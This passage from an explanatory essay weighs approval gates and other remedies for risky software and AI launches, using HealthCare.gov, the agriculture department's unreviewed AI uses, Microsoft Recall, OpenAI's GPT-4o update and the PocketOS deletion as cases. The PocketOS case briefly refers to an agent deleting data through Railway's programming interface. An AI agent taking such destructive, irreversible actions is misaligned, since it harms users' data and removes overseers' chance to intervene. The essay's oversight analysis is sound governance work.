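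A public date also changes what an official fears. Carroll found that military officials are blamed for a breach but not for a delay. HealthCare.gov's launch date was widely reported, so a delay would have been an immediate public failure, whereas a breach was only possible. The same official can therefore be too strict with an obscure system and too lenient with a famous one. Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out* blames a similar rush for the problems with Recall, which Microsoft was using to sell new PCs. OpenAI had not announced its GPT-4o update beforehand, but good usage figures were enough for it to go ahead.

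Unclear ownership makes it easier to sign off, because everyone can assume that somebody else has checked. GAO traced many of HealthCare.gov's weaknesses to CMS's failure to establish who was responsible for which part of the site's security. ThinkAdvisor's *GAO* (2014) reports that the health department later told the auditors that outside firms had finished testing with no high-risk warnings open, and that the auditors disagreed. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while others blamed Crane.

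Reviewers often lack the power to stop a launch. Teresa Fryer, then CMS's chief information security officer, recommended against opening HealthCare.gov on 1 October and was overruled, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. She objected to the missing tests and refused to sign the letter recommending a temporary authorisation. Security Magazine's *HealthCare.gov Reportedly Passes Security Testing* reports that once the December results came in, she told Congress she would support a new authorisation, a position made more credible by her earlier refusal.

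Staff also bypass a gate when it is slow. The agriculture department had its 73 uses on a list, so they were not shadow AI in the usual sense. But its inspectors warn that a list built on self-reporting gives a false sense of security and can lead to more shadow AI. Surveys of managers can't measure the problem well either. MSP Channel's *Alarming deficiencies in security readiness* reports a survey of 8,000 security and business leaders whose answers suggest that 51% of employees use approved AI tools from outside suppliers, but these leaders are poorly placed to count the tools that staff hide from them.

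### How many organisations check at all

In the 2025 edition of the World Economic Forum's annual survey of security leaders, 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, according to Arab News' *66% of organizations expect AI to have major cybersecurity impact in 2025* (2025). In the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the share was 64%, made up of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that check once. About a third still had no process.

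The rise of 27 percentage points is large, but the two surveys reached different people. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321 qualified respondents and the 2026 edition had 804. Neither sample was random. Even in random samples of these sizes, chance could move the first figure by only about five percentage points and the second by about three, far less than the rise. The World Economic Forum reports that the 2026 respondents included 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives, along with academics and people from civil society. If the new respondents came from organisations that take security more seriously, part of the rise would come from them and not from any change in practice.

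A bigger problem is that the question asks whether an organisation has a process, not whether teams follow it. The agriculture department could truthfully have answered yes, because its regulations require an authorisation for every system, even though 89% of its AI uses went without one. A better question would be how many of the AI tools an organisation started using last year went through the process first. Many respondents probably couldn't answer that, which would also be worth knowing.

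### Trying the remedies on the cases

| Remedy | Where it would have helped | Where it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| No login, purchase or network access without an approval on file | Agriculture department | GPT-4o and HealthCare.gov, which had approval |
| A reviewer's objection stops the launch until someone senior overrules it in writing | GPT-4o, if the testers' unease had counted as an objection | Agriculture department, where no reviewer saw most of the uses |
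| Outsiders attack the system before anyone announces a date | Recall | GPT-4o, whose fault needed no attacker |
| Approval lapses unless the team meets its conditions | HealthCare.gov, where it did help | PocketOS, where there was no approval to lapse |
| Code limits what the system can do, and someone can undo it | PocketOS | Recall, since nobody can take back a stolen history |

The first remedy is the strongest answer to teams that ignore a gate, but it depends on how quickly officials review uses. If the agriculture department blocked its 73 uses and its officials approved one a week, the last team would wait almost 17 months. Many staff would start using a public chatbot long before then. The department would need a quick approval route for uses that handle no personal data and take no actions, and would have to block the rest in stages, starting with the riskiest.

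Requiring a written reason is less effective than it seems. ThinkAdvisor's *HealthCare.gov security issues surface* (2013) reports that the HealthCare.gov memo described incomplete testing as creating a potentially high security risk, and the site opened anyway. The memo did later let reporters and auditors see what officials had known. Allowing only someone who doesn't gain from the launch to overrule a reviewer would probably be more effective, though the retailer may be too small to have such a person.

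Unlike the others, the last remedy doesn't rely on anyone resisting pressure. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but its programming interface, which agents use, deleted immediately. After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave both routes the same delay. An official with a deadline can't waive that delay, and a team in a hurry has little reason to try. OpenAI could similarly roll back GPT-4o because the old version was still available. The rollback limited the damage to a few days, but it could not undo the conversations people had already had.

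Supporters of stronger gates are right about the agriculture department, where nobody enforced the rule. Their case is weaker for GPT-4o, where another signature on the same favourable figures would have changed nothing. HealthCare.gov is a problem for the sceptics, because even a badly compromised approval produced a deadline for testing. CMS met that deadline for the enrolment system, though not for two other parts it had yet to finish building. The parts taken offline before opening day are a rare recorded example of a gate catching a problem. Most catches are never known outside the organisation, so public cases make gates look worse than they are.

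### What would show whether gates reduce harm

Simply comparing approved systems with unapproved ones would mislead, because organisations send their riskiest systems through the strictest review. Approved systems might therefore suffer more break-ins even if every review made its system safer.

The agriculture department's backlog offers a way round this. The department can't review 73 uses at once, so it could review the high-impact ones first and then draw lots for the order of the rest. After six months, testers who don't know which uses have been reviewed would attack them all and count the serious faults. Because the order was random, a difference between the reviewed and unreviewed uses would most likely come from the review.

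The department is too small to run this trial alone. If testers found a serious fault in 40% of the unreviewed uses and 20% of the reviewed ones, a trial would need about 80 uses in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, so several departments would have to pool theirs. A trial that counted real break-ins instead would need about 900 systems in each group, watched for a year, if review cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 5% to 2.5%.

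The trial should also track what staff do while they wait. If traffic from the department's network to public chatbots rises among the teams at the back of the queue, the gate is shifting some of the risk to tools that the fault count doesn't cover.

A second set of data would take very little work to collect. Each time somebody overrules a reviewer, the organisation records the objection, the reason for going ahead and what happened in the following year. It also records what happened in the year after each launch to which nobody objected. If the overruled launches go wrong no more often than the others, the reviewers are objecting to the wrong things. If they go wrong several times as often, the organisation has a reason to give its reviewers a veto. Such a record would include Fryer's objection and the unease of OpenAI's testers, which people know about only because both launches became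 public embarrassments.
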